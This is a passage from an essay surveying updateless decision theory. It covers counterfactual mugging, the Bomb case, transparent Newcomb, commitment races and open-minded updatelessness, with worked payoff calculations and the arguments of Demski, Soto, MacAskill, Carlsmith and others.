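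The results are less strange when influence runs equally in both directions. Suppose only Alice and Bob are involved, each can pay $1 to send the other $3, and a button shows whether their influence on each other is 0.5 or 0.1. Paying is worth 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 if the influence is strong and 0.1 × $3 − $1 = −$0.70 if it is weak. If the two are equally likely, always paying is worth −$0.10, never paying is worth $0, and paying only if the influence is strong is worth $0.25. Each would therefore pay up to $0.25 for the information. Using it causes no trouble because Alice's influence on Bob is strong in exactly the cases where his influence on her is strong.

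### Which evidence is safe to use?

Even for agents that choose policies, the arrangement would fail if Alice updated on her own choice before estimating Carol's influence. She would always conclude that Carol has none, because whatever Carol does, the probability that Alice did x′ is 1 given that she did x′ and 0 given that she did something else. Alice would then no longer have any reason to help Carol.

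Other evidence can change Alice's estimate of Carol's influence, but it won't lower it on average. Let e be something Alice might observe that is neither her own choice nor an effect of it. By the no-prediction assumption, Carol's prior probability for e is the same whether she does x or y. Averaging over the possible observations therefore gives

Σₑ P_C(e) [P_C(x′ | x, e) − P_C(x′ | y, e)] = P_C(x′ | x) − P_C(x′ | y).

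Learning e may lead Alice to help Carol more in some cases and less in others, but she can't expect it to make her neglect Carol overall. The assumption plays a similar role to Schwarz's condition on Good's theorem, which requires that an agent's act not change the probability of what the agent will see.

An agent that updates on everything is less protected from harmful information, because new evidence can weaken its correlation with agents it hoped to influence, or create correlations with agents its earlier self had no reason to help. A comment in *evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections* tentatively suggests that learning a lot about a partner helps when agents need to verify each other's cooperation but may hurt when they rely only on correlation.

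An updating agent may also learn too much about its own bargaining position. Suppose, with invented amounts, that Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of gaining power, and whoever gains it can pay $1 to give the other $3. If they are sure to make the same decision, a policy of helping is worth 0.5 × $3 − 0.5 × $1 = $1 to each of them beforehand. Once Alice learns she has power, helping costs her $1 and brings her nothing. If both will act on what they learn, Alice has a reason to avoid finding out. Finnveden thinks a suitable successor could avoid both problems, but he doesn't know exactly what algorithm it would use.

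### What if agents can predict each other?

Alice's choice of the defector depends on her having no evidence about Bob's program. If deploying UEDT raised the probability that Bob would deploy it by more than 10 percentage points, her expected gain would exceed the $1 her program loses by cooperating. She would then deploy UEDT even without a prediction, because of her own correlation with Bob rather than the correlation between the programs.

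Alice's choice would also change if the programs could inspect each other. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview about games played by computer programs, describes programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. Suppose each UEDT program reads the other program's code and cooperates only if that program is also UEDT. Deploying UEDT is then worth 0.5 × $9 = $4.50 to Alice, and deploying the defector is worth nothing. Finnveden agrees that UEDT would be much better in this case. His assumption excludes both this case and any race between the two sides to commit first.

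The advice not to investigate one's own influence fails in Newcomb's problem too. Suppose the predictor is equally likely to be 99% accurate or to be guessing at random. Taking one box is better by $979,000 if the predictor is accurate, but taking both is better by $1,000 if it is guessing. An agent that plans to take both boxes only if it learns that the predictor is guessing expects to gain 0.5 × $1,000 = $500 from this information.

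In Optional Newcomb, the successor an evidential agent builds depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the predictor foresees rewriting, the agent builds a successor that looks and takes one box. If the choice of successor gives no evidence about the prediction, the agent treats the chance of a full box as fixed and builds a successor that takes both boxes, because taking both is worth $1,000 more. The agent has no reason in either case to pay the $1 to avoid looking.

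## What does it cost to keep to a policy after learning that it loses?

In Optional Newcomb, an agent that keeps to its policy after looking gives up $1,000 but usually leaves with $1 million. In some other problems, the agent learns that its policy has lost and that following it can no longer bring any benefit. An updateless agent would follow it anyway, as would a resolute agent that had planned beforehand, and the loss would range from $100 to the agent's life, depending on the problem.

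### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor asks for $100 if a fair coin lands heads, and gives a prize on tails to agents that would have paid on heads. Suppose the prize is $1,000 and the predictor is never wrong. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, though, an agent that pays is simply $100 poorer.

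Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, sets the prize at $10,000 and rules out the obvious reasons for paying. The agent first hears about the game after the toss, so it can't have signed a contract that penalises it for refusing. It will never meet the predictor again, so it has no reputation to protect. Nesov also asks readers who believe in many quantum worlds to assume that the coin lands the same way in nearly all of them, so the agent can't be paying to benefit luckier copies of itself.

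An updateless agent pays anyway because both results keep their original weight, as *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) explains. With these amounts, paying is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time.

A reader of Nesov's post suggested a more familiar version. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left, one of which must win. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you with his own money, and it loses. Do you owe him $100? Two people said yes, one of them because the ticket was worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Others pointed out that you have to go on living near Bob and may want him to do the same again. Those are ordinary reasons to pay that Nesov's agent doesn't have. The cases also differ because it is unclear whether Bob would have kept the winnings from a neighbour who wouldn't have paid him back.

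### Why the guarantee and the cost come together

A small change turns counterfactual mugging into an offer of free information. Suppose the agent can either look at the coin before deciding whether to pay on heads or decide while the coin is still covered, and the predictor is equally accurate in both cases.

| | Heads | Tails | Value beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to pay while the coin is covered | −$100 | $1,000 | $450 |
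| Decide to refuse while the coin is covered | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Look, and pay on seeing heads | −$100 | $1,000 | $450 |
| Look, and refuse on seeing heads | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An updating agent will refuse to pay if it sees heads, so looking is worth nothing to it, while deciding early is worth $450. It would therefore pay up to $450 to keep the coin covered. This is true of an evidential agent, and also of a causal agent if the predictor makes its prediction after any early decision, because deciding early to pay then helps bring about the $1,000. Both kinds of agent avoid the information in that version, so evidentialism can't be the cause of the avoidance.

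If free information never harms an agent, looking must be worth at least $450 to it. Only a policy of paying after seeing heads achieves this, so an agent with that guarantee must be willing to hand over $100 that it knows it will never get back.

The same argument applies whenever an updating agent would avoid free information. Let V₀ be the value of the best act without looking, and let Vᵤ be the value, judged beforehand, of looking and then doing whatever seems best by the updated credences. The updating agent avoids the information when Vᵤ is less than V₀. If the information doesn't harm an agent, that agent's policy must be worth at least V₀, so it must differ from the updating agent's policy. Ties aside, there must be some observation after which the agent does something that the updating agent would rate as worse.

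How much this matters depends on the problem. In XOR Blackmail, an updating evidential agent would rather pay, but a causal decision theorist would say that refusing costs the homeowner nothing. In counterfactual mugging, everyone agrees that paying after heads leaves the agent $100 worse off. The agent that decides while the coin is covered also loses $100 whenever the coin lands heads, but it doesn't yet know about the loss.

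### Bomb

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes a case with a much greater loss. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will slowly burn the agent to death if it takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left because she predicted that the agent would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would not have put a bomb there. She makes one mistake in every trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions, and she left a note explaining what she did. The agent has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and knows that nobody will ever predict its acts again.

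Causal and evidential agents that update pay $100 and live. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes Left. An updateless evidential agent does the same if the predictor predicted what it would do on seeing the bomb. Suppose burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars. An agent whose policy is to take Left will find a bomb there only if the predictor has made a mistake, so the policy's expected cost is D/10²⁴ dollars. The policy of taking Right on seeing the bomb costs $100 almost every time. Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶.

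The proviso about the predictor matters because, as Wei Dai points out in the discussion under MacAskill's essay, the story doesn't say what the predictor's simulation of the agent saw. If the simulated agent saw no bomb, it would have taken Left, which was free and safe. In that case, a real agent that sees a bomb knows that the predictor has made one of her rare mistakes, and even an updateless agent takes Right. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* avoids this problem by specifying that the predictor considers exactly the situation in which the agent sees a bomb in Left.

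MacAskill thinks we should reject any theory that recommends taking Left. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. Expected utility is a way of dealing with uncertainty, and here there is none, because the agent knows the bomb is in the box, however unlikely that was beforehand.

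Abram Demski replies that taking Left is optimal by the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill tells the story from the standpoint of someone who has already seen the bomb, but he also gives the predictor's failure rate, so things could have gone differently. Demski thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it, and that we should judge the agents by how well they do over that whole process. If 10²⁴ agents with a policy of taking Left went through it, about one would burn to death and the rest would save $100 each.

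This reply can't rest only on how rare the disaster is, because in counterfactual mugging half of the agents that follow the best policy lose money. Anyone who defends both choices has to claim that the probabilities from before the observation are still the right ones to use, whether the loss is common or rare.

The rarity also makes the story hard to accept as told. Anyone who planned to take Left and then saw a bomb there would have excellent reason to doubt that the predictor was so accurate. An updateless agent can allow for this in advance. Suppose it values its life at $10 million and thinks there is a probability q that someone puts a bomb in Left whatever the agent would do. Taking Left then costs at least q × $10 million in expectation, so it is the worse policy if q is above 1 in 100,000. Almost any real person would have at least that much doubt, which may explain part of the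 intuition that one should take Right. But this doesn't answer MacAskill, who can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts.

MacAskill also objects that judging choices by the prior gives bad advice in everyday life. Suppose he expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. By his prior, he says, he should order avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by that prior is to order whichever sandwich he turns out to like, so an updateless agent also orders hummus. Its choices differ from those of an updating agent only when its policy affects more than the case it is in, as happens when somebody is predicting it.

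### A visibly empty box

In Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, an updateless agent may knowingly leave with nothing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines an agent that sees $1,000 in the left-hand box and nothing in the right-hand one. It can take both boxes or only the right-hand one. The demon who filled the boxes is very good at predicting but sometimes makes mistakes. If the agent takes only the right-hand box, it will leave with nothing, because its choice now can't put a million dollars inside.

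As in Optional Newcomb, the best policy depends on the prediction rule. An updateless agent that sees an empty box takes only that box if the demon's prediction considers what the agent would do in that case, but not otherwise. Suppose the demon supplies the million only to agents that would take just that box whether they saw it full or empty, and is right 99% of the time. Under the best policy, the agent then gets nothing 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, it gets $1,000,000 and leaves $1,000 behind.

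The table compares these losses with each policy's gain, judged beforehand, over an updating agent's policy. The figure for the empty box assumes the stricter rule.

| | Loss to an agent in this position | Chance of being in it under the policy | Gain from the policy, judged beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after seeing heads | $100 | 50% | $450 |
| Take only a visibly empty box | $1,000 | 1% | $979,000 |
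| Take Left after seeing the bomb | Its life, less $100 saved | 1 in 10²⁴ | Almost $100 |

A policy can be worth choosing in advance even if its benefit is small compared with its worst possible loss. In Bomb, the policy of taking Left gains the agent less than $100 on average and can kill them. Someone who finds this trade absurd could object that no finite sum makes up for burning to death, but then even an updateless agent would take Right. People who accept a tiny risk of death to save money or time can't easily make this objection.

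### The agent that has to bear the loss

Suppose your house didn't burn down last year, and an insurer now asks you for last year's premium. It says it would have paid your claim if there had been a fire, but only if you were the sort of person who would pay the premium now. Buying insurance before a year begins makes sense because the house might burn down, but you would be paying after learning that it hadn't. An agent that sees heads is in the same position. It gets nothing in exchange for its $100, even though the policy was a good bet beforehand.

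In another of Schwarz's examples, you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public, and you can keep it secret by paying a blackmailer $1. You will never be in this situation again. He thinks it would be insane not to pay. You already face blackmail and can't now choose not to, even if it may be true that people who are known to refuse seldom face it. Schwarz concedes that this isn't much of an argument against people who would refuse, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

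Schwarz also questions the claim that agents that keep to such policies do better. Among people who see the same thing in the right-hand box, those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more. The agents that always take one box do better only if we also count how much more likely they are to see the million. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should take this into account. But the best design would depend on the environment, since somebody might reward agents that choose by updating.

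A reader of Nesov's post made the same point with a second predictor, "No-mega", that gives money to anyone who would have refused to pay in counterfactual mugging. Suppose it gives them $1,000, and the agent will meet it with probability p and otherwise face the original coin toss. Paying is then the better policy only if (1 − p) × $450 is more than p × $1,000, which requires p to be below about 31%. So an updateless agent pays only if, by its prior, it expects to gain more from predictors that reward paying than from those that reward refusing.

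MacAskill would judge acts and dispositions separately. On the view he favours, causal decision theory applies to anything we can evaluate, so it can recommend becoming the kind of person who pays while still counting the payment as irrational. Parfit answered Gauthier in much the same way. *Functional Decision Theory* argues that we would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed the theory, because its followers get more of what they want. MacAskill replies that this depends on what we know. If the predictions were already made, we would hope that she takes one box if we didn't know what was in them, but both if we could see the contents and she couldn't.

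The parent's hopes change because the parent has learned something. A defender of policies can accept this and still ask why the daughter should choose as the informed parent would want. If she chose that way and the predictor knew it, the parent would almost always see an empty box.

### Caring about oneself in particular

Wei Dai thinks a version of the Bomb argument works for humans. His updateless decision theory assigns utility to whole histories of the world, but he suggests that a person may also have "indexical" values, which depend on which individual in that history he is. Someone with such values wants to avoid burning to death himself and doesn't care in the same way about someone exactly like him.

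Suppose the predictor works by simulating the agent as it looks at a bomb. An agent that sees a bomb then can't tell whether it is real or simulated. If it is simulated, it will stop existing as soon as it chooses, so a selfish agent has nothing to gain or lose. If it is real, taking Left will kill it. A selfish agent therefore takes Right. Dai says his theory can't reach this answer because it effectively makes the agent altruistic towards its copies.

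Another participant replied that even a selfish person would want to bind himself to Left before opening his eyes, so the supposedly correct choice of Right would only reflect his failure to make a useful commitment. Dai answered that the person could say he made no such commitment and that, given his values, it is now rational to take Right. Dai didn't know how to rebut this without showing that indexical values are mistaken. He thinks these values matter less for artificial agents, since it doesn't seem to make sense to build an AI with such selfish values.

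If Dai is right, people who disagree about Bomb may partly be disagreeing about what the agent cares about. But this doesn't settle counterfactual mugging, because the predictor there doesn't have to simulate anyone, and an agent with no selfish values could still refuse to pay. It might want the $100 for a charity, see that the coin has landed heads, and conclude that paying would only leave the charity with less.

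### In defence of the policy

Guaranteed Payoffs poses a particular difficulty for people who take one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent that obeys the principle takes both boxes once it can see what is in them. An evidential agent that does this, but takes one box when it can't see, will pay not to see the contents in Optional Newcomb. An evidentialist who wants to keep Guaranteed Payoffs must therefore either accept that free information can be harmful or give up one-boxing.

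Carlsmith, in *Can you control the past?*, also sees a close connection between one-boxing and giving up a known payoff. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes, whatever was in it. An agent that takes one box is already rejecting advice that it knows a better informed friend would give. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz discusses a principle that forbids choosing an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would make you better off. Causal decision theorists can accept this principle, which rules out one-boxing. It is stronger than Guaranteed Payoffs because it applies even if the agent doesn't know what either act will pay.

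Refusing to pay can also leave an agent worse off however the coin lands. Suppose the predictor asks for $100 after either result, and then gives the agent $1,000 if it would also have paid after the opposite result. An agent that always pays gains $900 whichever result comes up, so its policy is not a gamble on a good result. An agent that never pays gets nothing. Yet a causal agent refuses each time, because paying after one result has no effect on what it would have done after the other. The example is less of a problem for an updating evidential agent, which may take its own payment as a sign that it would have paid after the other result too.

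Carlsmith doesn't think "burning money for certain" is a decisive objection to a policy. He would be happy to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker after reaching the city. To check that this isn't due to gratitude or promise-keeping, he recommends imagining a nasty, non-conscious machine that asks him to burn the money in the street and destroys itself before he reaches the cash machine. In the desert, he would fit himself with a bomb that would blow off his arm if he later refused. He asks why he shouldn't skip the bomb and learn to keep commitments instead.

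Carlsmith also gives a case in which keeping to the policy is far worse. Aliens want to enslave humanity, and you have a button that destroys the world. They will invade only if they predict that you won't press it. Being enslaved is better than dying, and being free is much better than either. The utilities here are invented: 100 for freedom, 10 for slavery and 0 for death. If the aliens predict correctly 99% of the time, a policy of pressing the button is worth 99 and a policy of not pressing it is worth 10.9. But if the aliens invade anyway, the policy still requires you to press the button, even though doing so can no longer deter them. He notes that people who control nuclear weapons face the same kind of problem.

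Some cases support keeping to the policy more strongly than others. In counterfactual mugging, the loss is small, the agent was as likely to gain as to lose, and the possible gain was ten times the loss. In Bomb, taking Left is the better policy only if the agent can trust a very small probability. The alien case requires less precision. With the utilities above, pressing the button is the better policy if the aliens are right more than about 53% of the time, but a failure destroys the world. An agent may reasonably be more willing to pay $100 than to burn to death, because it has less to lose if it has misjudged the predictor. But if the probabilities are exactly as stated, this reason for treating the cases differently disappears, and an agent that insists on never being harmed by free information has to follow the best policy in every case where looking is neutral.

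### A standpoint that forgets what one knows

Carlsmith sees a harder problem in choosing the standpoint from which to judge policies. An updateless agent must "forget" some of what it knows, such as how the coin landed, and remember the rest. An agent that hears about the game before the toss can use the credences it had then. But Nesov's agent first hears about the game after the toss. It never knew the rules while it was still unsure about the coin, so it has to construct that standpoint.

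Whether the agent should pay depends on the standpoint it judges from. If it takes into account the rules but not the result, paying is worth $450. If it takes both into account, paying is worth −$100. If it takes neither into account, the value of paying depends on how likely the agent thought it was to meet this predictor compared with one that rewards the opposite behaviour. Carlsmith says he doesn't know what should decide between such standpoints.

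Carlsmith also points out that Guaranteed Payoffs can protect an agent from its own mistakes. An agent that refuses any option it is certain is worse than another will reject some absurd plans, even if it can't say what was wrong with the reasoning behind them. An agent that gives up this rule can no longer treat a plan's obvious badness in its present situation as a reason to reject it. His example is a policy of burning oneself as an offering to the average of all logically impossible gods.

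## What if the prior the agent plans from is wrong?

An updateless agent judges free information by its prior, and the policy-level proof holds for any prior, however inaccurate. Suppose the agent in the racing example still believes that Eclipse has an 80% chance of winning with the champion and a 20% chance without him, but the champion has taken a bribe, and the true chances are 20% with him and 80% without. The agent calculates from its prior that checking who the jockey is will be worth $1, so it checks and bets only if the champion rides. This policy actually loses $1 on average, while betting without checking would gain $1, so checking costs the agent $2.

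An updating agent with the same prior would make the same bets, so this problem is not specific to updateless agents. Over many races, both agents could notice how often the champion loses and bet differently, because a policy can make later bets depend on earlier results. A bad prior harms an updateless agent more than an updating one when the payoff in one case depends on what the agent would do in another, because the updateless agent keeps giving weight to possibilities that the updating agent has ruled out.

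### Imaginary lizards

In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines an agent that started life 50% confident that it would end up in Lizard World, where lizards reward anyone whose policy is to choose as an updating agent would. In fact it lives on Earth, where it meets the predictor from counterfactual mugging and hears that the coin landed heads. The lizards have the same effect as No-mega, the predictor that rewards agents for refusing to pay. If they offer $1,000, the agent's initial 50% credence is more than enough to make it refuse, even after a lifetime on Earth without meeting a lizard.

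Demski thinks it is a large assumption that nothing else in an agent's prior outweighs the predictor's offer. An agent needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it is in, and such a prior gives some weight to many strange worlds. Even a one-in-a-million credence in Lizard World would make the agent refuse if the lizards offered more than about $450 million.

A defender of updateless agents can reply that such agents depart from what is best in their actual situation only for a good reason. Demski answers that a reason can be good according to the prior without actually being good. Philosophers who pose a decision problem stipulate that the prior describes the situation correctly, but a real agent has to get its prior from somewhere, and that prior may be wrong.

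Demski also imagines that the predictor returns every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, the predictor would have paid $10,000 a week to agents that would have kept paying. Judged by the prior, the hundredth payment is as good a bet as the first, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski expects many people who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week.

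Under a rule called Eventual Learning, the agent chooses policies using credences that lag behind its evidence but eventually take every observation into account, so it would stop paying. If the predictor tossed a new coin each week, however, an agent with a suitable lag could keep paying, because it would not yet have updated on the latest toss.

The main objection is that an agent that foresees this change would want to rewrite itself so that it never updates. Demski answered in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents wouldn't rewrite themselves too. The following year, Demski and colleagues proved this for agents that compare whole policies, provided that Policy Fairness holds, which somewhat weakens the 2024 answer. But a broad prior may well include worlds that reward agents for rewriting themselves, and Policy Fairness would then fail.

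Demski also tries replacing the fixed prior with a bargain between the two possible results of the toss. Suppose the agent starts with $500, the predictor comes five times, and the bargain maximises the product of the agent's final wealth in the two cases. If the agent pays every time, it ends up with $50,500 in one case and nothing in the other, so the product is zero. The product is largest if it pays twice, which leaves it with $20,500 or $300. He admits this is hand-waving, because the agent gains nothing from the bargain in the case where it pays.

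### An unknown digit of pi

Martín Soto, who has worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about mathematics, argued in 2024 that agents face a trade-off between learning and strategic advantage. In his main example, the predictor plays counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi in place of a coin. It asks for $100 if the digit is odd. If the digit is even, it gives $1,000 to agents that would have paid. (To show that it hasn't picked a digit that suits it, the predictor could ask the agent for a random number before explaining the game, and use the digit in that position.)

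An agent that hasn't calculated the digit thinks odd and even are equally likely, so it considers a policy of paying to be worth $450. If it works out that the digit is odd and updates on this, it will refuse to pay. It therefore has a reason not to do the calculation. But it also has reasons to learn mathematics, which may help it in many situations it can't foresee.

An agent that could foresee which facts it will learn and where they will matter would face no trade-off. Suppose it knows that the digit will matter only in the predictor's game and in a television quiz. It can plan to use the digit in the quiz and to pay the predictor whatever the digit is. Under this policy, learning the digit can't harm the agent as judged by its prior, as the policy-level proof implies. Soto argues that agents usually don't know which facts they will learn or where those facts will matter, so they can't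 write out such a policy for everything.

Soto argues that an agent that learns everything and then decides which facts to use faces the same problem when it makes that decision. Once it learns that the digit is odd, it must decide whether to use this fact in the predictor's game. If it bases the decision on everything it knows, it will use the fact and refuse to pay, because it knows that there is no $1,000 to win. If it decides without relying on the digit, it is following a policy chosen from the prior. Any further procedure for choosing between these two ways of deciding would have the same problem.

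One reader suggested doing the calculation in a sealed program that reports only facts that are safe and useful to know. Soto thinks this runs into the same regress, because what the program reports either depends on the digit or doesn't. If the program reported nothing only when the digit was odd, for instance, the agent could infer from the missing report that the digit was odd.

### Knowing a fact and acting on it

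Yudkowsky objected to Soto's description of updateless agents as afraid of information. He claimed that such an agent never needs to stay ignorant unless others punish it for looking. He wrote that learning, for an updateless agent, just means responding to new information as its past self would have wanted.

Soto agreed, and conceded that his talk of fear may have been an unfair caricature. He restated the trade-off as whether the agent's acts should depend on a fact. If they do, the agent can respond better to its circumstances, but others may be able to exploit its responses. Soto thinks no rule can settle this for every prior. Agents with different priors will answer differently, and they have to answer before they have learned much.

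The two positions are compatible. Yudkowsky is right that an updateless agent expects no harm from knowing more, as the policy-level proof shows. Soto asks how well the agent will actually do, which the proof doesn't address.

*Understanding Trust* contains an example in which the right answer depends on how a predictor works. The predictor asks for $10 if a coin lands heads, and may give the agent $100 if it lands tails. The coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and the agent first sees some practice tosses. After ten practice heads in a row, its credence that the next toss will be heads is 11/12. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those ten heads, the best policy is to refuse, because

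1/12 × $100 − 11/12 × $10 ≈ −$0.83.

But the predictor might set the chance of the prize equal to the agent's overall probability of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses the agent could have seen. The best policy is then to pay regardless of what the practice tosses show. Demski and colleagues conclude that an updateless agent acts as if it had updated on the practice tosses exactly when the predictor takes them into account. An agent that is wrong about the predictor's method will therefore use the evidence when it shouldn't, or ignore it when it should use it.

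### Commitment races

Mistaken priors are especially dangerous when several agents plan around one another. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. Such agents give in to credible threats, and they make threats whenever they expect others to give in. Each can therefore gain by committing before the others do.

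The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive straight on) or yield. The payoffs to one driver might be:

| | Other driver yields | Other driver dares |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | 1 | −10 |
| Yield | 0 | −1 |

A driver who is 95% sure that the other will yield expects 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 from daring and 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05 from yielding. So she dares, as would anyone more than 90% sure. If both drivers are that sure, they crash and each loses 10, even though each chose the better option given her own prior.

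Watching the other car before choosing doesn't necessarily help a driver. Suppose she thinks the other driver is one of two types. A "responsive" driver predicts her policy and chooses the best response to it, while a "committed" driver dares no matter what she does.

| Policy | Other is responsive | Other is committed |
|---|---|---|
| Dare whatever she sees | 1 | −10 |
| Yield if the other dares, dare if the other yields | −1 | −1 |

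Daring regardless is the better of these policies if she is more than 9/11 (about 82%) sure that the other driver is responsive. Suppose two drivers are both that sure about each other and both adopt this policy. Each sees the other dare and dares anyway, so they crash. By her own prior, neither has lost anything by being able to look, so the guarantee about free information holds for both drivers even though they crash.

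According to Kokotajlo, who is first in a commitment race depends on what each agent has learned about the other by the time it commits, not on clock time. Soto adds that an agent can learn about its rival just by thinking about what the rival is likely to do. An agent that fears learning this way may commit after very little thought, and so plan from a worse prior.

In Kokotajlo's example, two artificial agents decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently because they use different formulas from bargaining theory for a fair division. When they meet many years later, each counts the other's demands as bullying, and they go to war. Kokotajlo argues that even such capable agents may not see this coming, because the incentive to commit early acts on them before they are wise enough. He holds this view tentatively and isn't certain that the problem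 is big. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

Greater intelligence may not solve the problem either. Soto compares it to the board game Go, where a stronger program can beat a human more easily but has no better odds against a copy of itself. Agents that get better at cooperating may also get better at taking advantage of each other.

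Another reply to Soto is that an agent shouldn't always make the best response to a rival's commitment. In Chicken, it could first offer to toss a coin to decide who yields, which gives each side an expected payoff of 0. If the rival has already committed to daring, the agent dares with a probability just above 1/11. The rival then expects less than 0, and would have done better to accept the toss. By punishing the rival this way, the agent expects about 0.8 less than it would get by yielding. Soto objects that the rival may have a different idea of fairness and punish the agent for acting on its own idea.

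*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed that each side avoid simulating the other until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw. The remaining claim is that the solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster. The original proposal also had a drawback, since an agent that commits before thinking about its rival has to rely on a less informed prior.

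### Updating on calculations but not on observations

Some people in these debates think an agent should update on its own calculations but ignore its observations when it compares policies. Such an agent pays when the predictor's coin lands heads, but refuses to pay once it has worked out that the digit of pi is odd. Treating mathematics differently makes sense because, as Demski and colleagues point out, an agent that has had no time to think may believe almost anything about mathematics, so the plans it would have made then are close to arbitrary.

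The proposal stops agents from avoiding evidence about coins, but not about mathematics. In the digit game, the agent would pay up to $450 not to do the calculation, just as an updating agent would pay to keep the coin covered. It therefore seems too strong to claim, as one supporter does, that the proposal never discourages clear thinking and so gives agents no reason to rush into commitments. The supporter accepts that the agent would do badly in such games but expects them to be rare, and suggests that the agent could build another agent to play them.

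Soto doubts that such cases are rare in substance, because bargaining between agents that predict each other often has the same structure. Following the philosopher W. V. Quine, he also doubts that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation. An agent that reads a digit off a calculator has both seen a display and learned a mathematical fact, so it isn't obvious whether the rule for observations or the rule for calculations applies. Even if every agent drew the line in the same place, some might gain an advantage by refusing to update on mathematics too.

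A review of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* favours a similar division, with a fixed prior for physics and ordinary learning for logic. The reviewer believes a formal version would imply something like Eventual Learning, but hasn't yet proved it.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An agent's prior may also omit a possibility. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) discuss Alice, who plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first. She assumes that the predictor responds to her policy, so she plans to dare whatever it does, expecting it to foresee this and yield. Then she sees it dare, and realises for the first time that it might be committed to daring whatever her policy is, a type they call "crazy".

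A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its old policy and crashes if the predictor really is committed. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have had at the start, had it thought of this possibility, and follows the best policy by that prior. It doesn't condition on having seen the predictor dare. If Alice decides that she should have given each type a probability of one half, daring is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 10 = −4.5 and yielding is worth −1, so she yields. With the payoffs used here, she yields if the revised prior gives the committed type more than 2/11, about 18%. (Macé and colleagues score a win as 0 instead of 1, which lowers the threshold to 1/10.)

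The main objection is that a rival can exploit an open-minded agent. A responsive predictor that knows Alice is open-minded will dare on purpose, so that she thinks of the committed type and yields. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded agent would have got 1. In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, Kokotajlo argues that the commitment race would start again, with agents committing to strange strategies so that others would notice them, revise their priors and give way.

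The reply there is that Alice would have wanted to yield anyway if she had thought of both types from the start, so she is no worse off than a fully aware agent. Kokotajlo answers that one could say the same of anyone who gives in to threats. The defender then asks whether he thinks an agent should dare no matter how likely the other driver is to be committed. This exchange doesn't solve the race, but it does show that an open-minded agent has less reason to fear thinking, because it accepts that a prior informed by more possibilities is a better guide.

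Macé and colleagues also describe a version in which Alice revises her policy only if doing so wouldn't let anyone exploit her. She would keep daring in this game, even though yielding is better by the prior she now endorses. They think this version gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation.

Open-mindedness weakens the guarantee about free information. Before the game, Alice thinks that daring without seeing the predictor's move is worth 1. If the predictor is responsive and she can see its move, she ends up with −1, so she would have done better to cover her eyes, judging by her original prior. But covering her eyes gains nothing under a revised prior that gives the committed type a probability above 2/11, because her best option is then worth −1 whether she looks or not. So the agent will be glad it looked, judging by its revised prior, but it has to decide whether to look before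 it has that prior.

The method also needs a way to set the revised prior. Macé and colleagues mention giving every possibility equal weight, favouring simpler hypotheses, and keeping the ratios between the agent's old credences. They note an objection to keeping the ratios, that a new possibility may be relevant to how the old ones compare. In the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of them adds that an agent may revise its prior by reflecting on how to set priors in general.

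Demski argues for this kind of revision with a case about designing an AI. Suppose its designers know exactly what humans value and want it to plan from the human prior, but they don't know which of two candidates is that prior, and the AI could find out. Planning from an even mixture of the two might lead to a catastrophe by the standards of the correct one, so the designers would want the AI to learn which is correct and use it. Demski thinks people are in a similar position because they are still working out which prior they endorse. But his case doesn't give a general rule for when to revise. As of May 2026, LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* still described the approach as an attempt to combine the advantages of updating and not updating.

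### Assuming that few facts are harmful

Learning theory has a similar difficulty with exploration, because an agent can't safely find out how the world works if one wrong step might ruin its prospects for good. Theorists often assume there are no such traps, and they could likewise assume that few facts are harmful to learn. Demski suggests assuming a limit on how much an agent's acts in one possible situation can affect its payoffs in others. An updateless agent whose prior included this limit might eventually act on what it had learned, without any change to its decision rule. Soto reports that a researcher who writes as Diffractor has found, in unpublished work, that under an assumption of this kind, updateless policies that do well in the long run aren't very hard to compute.

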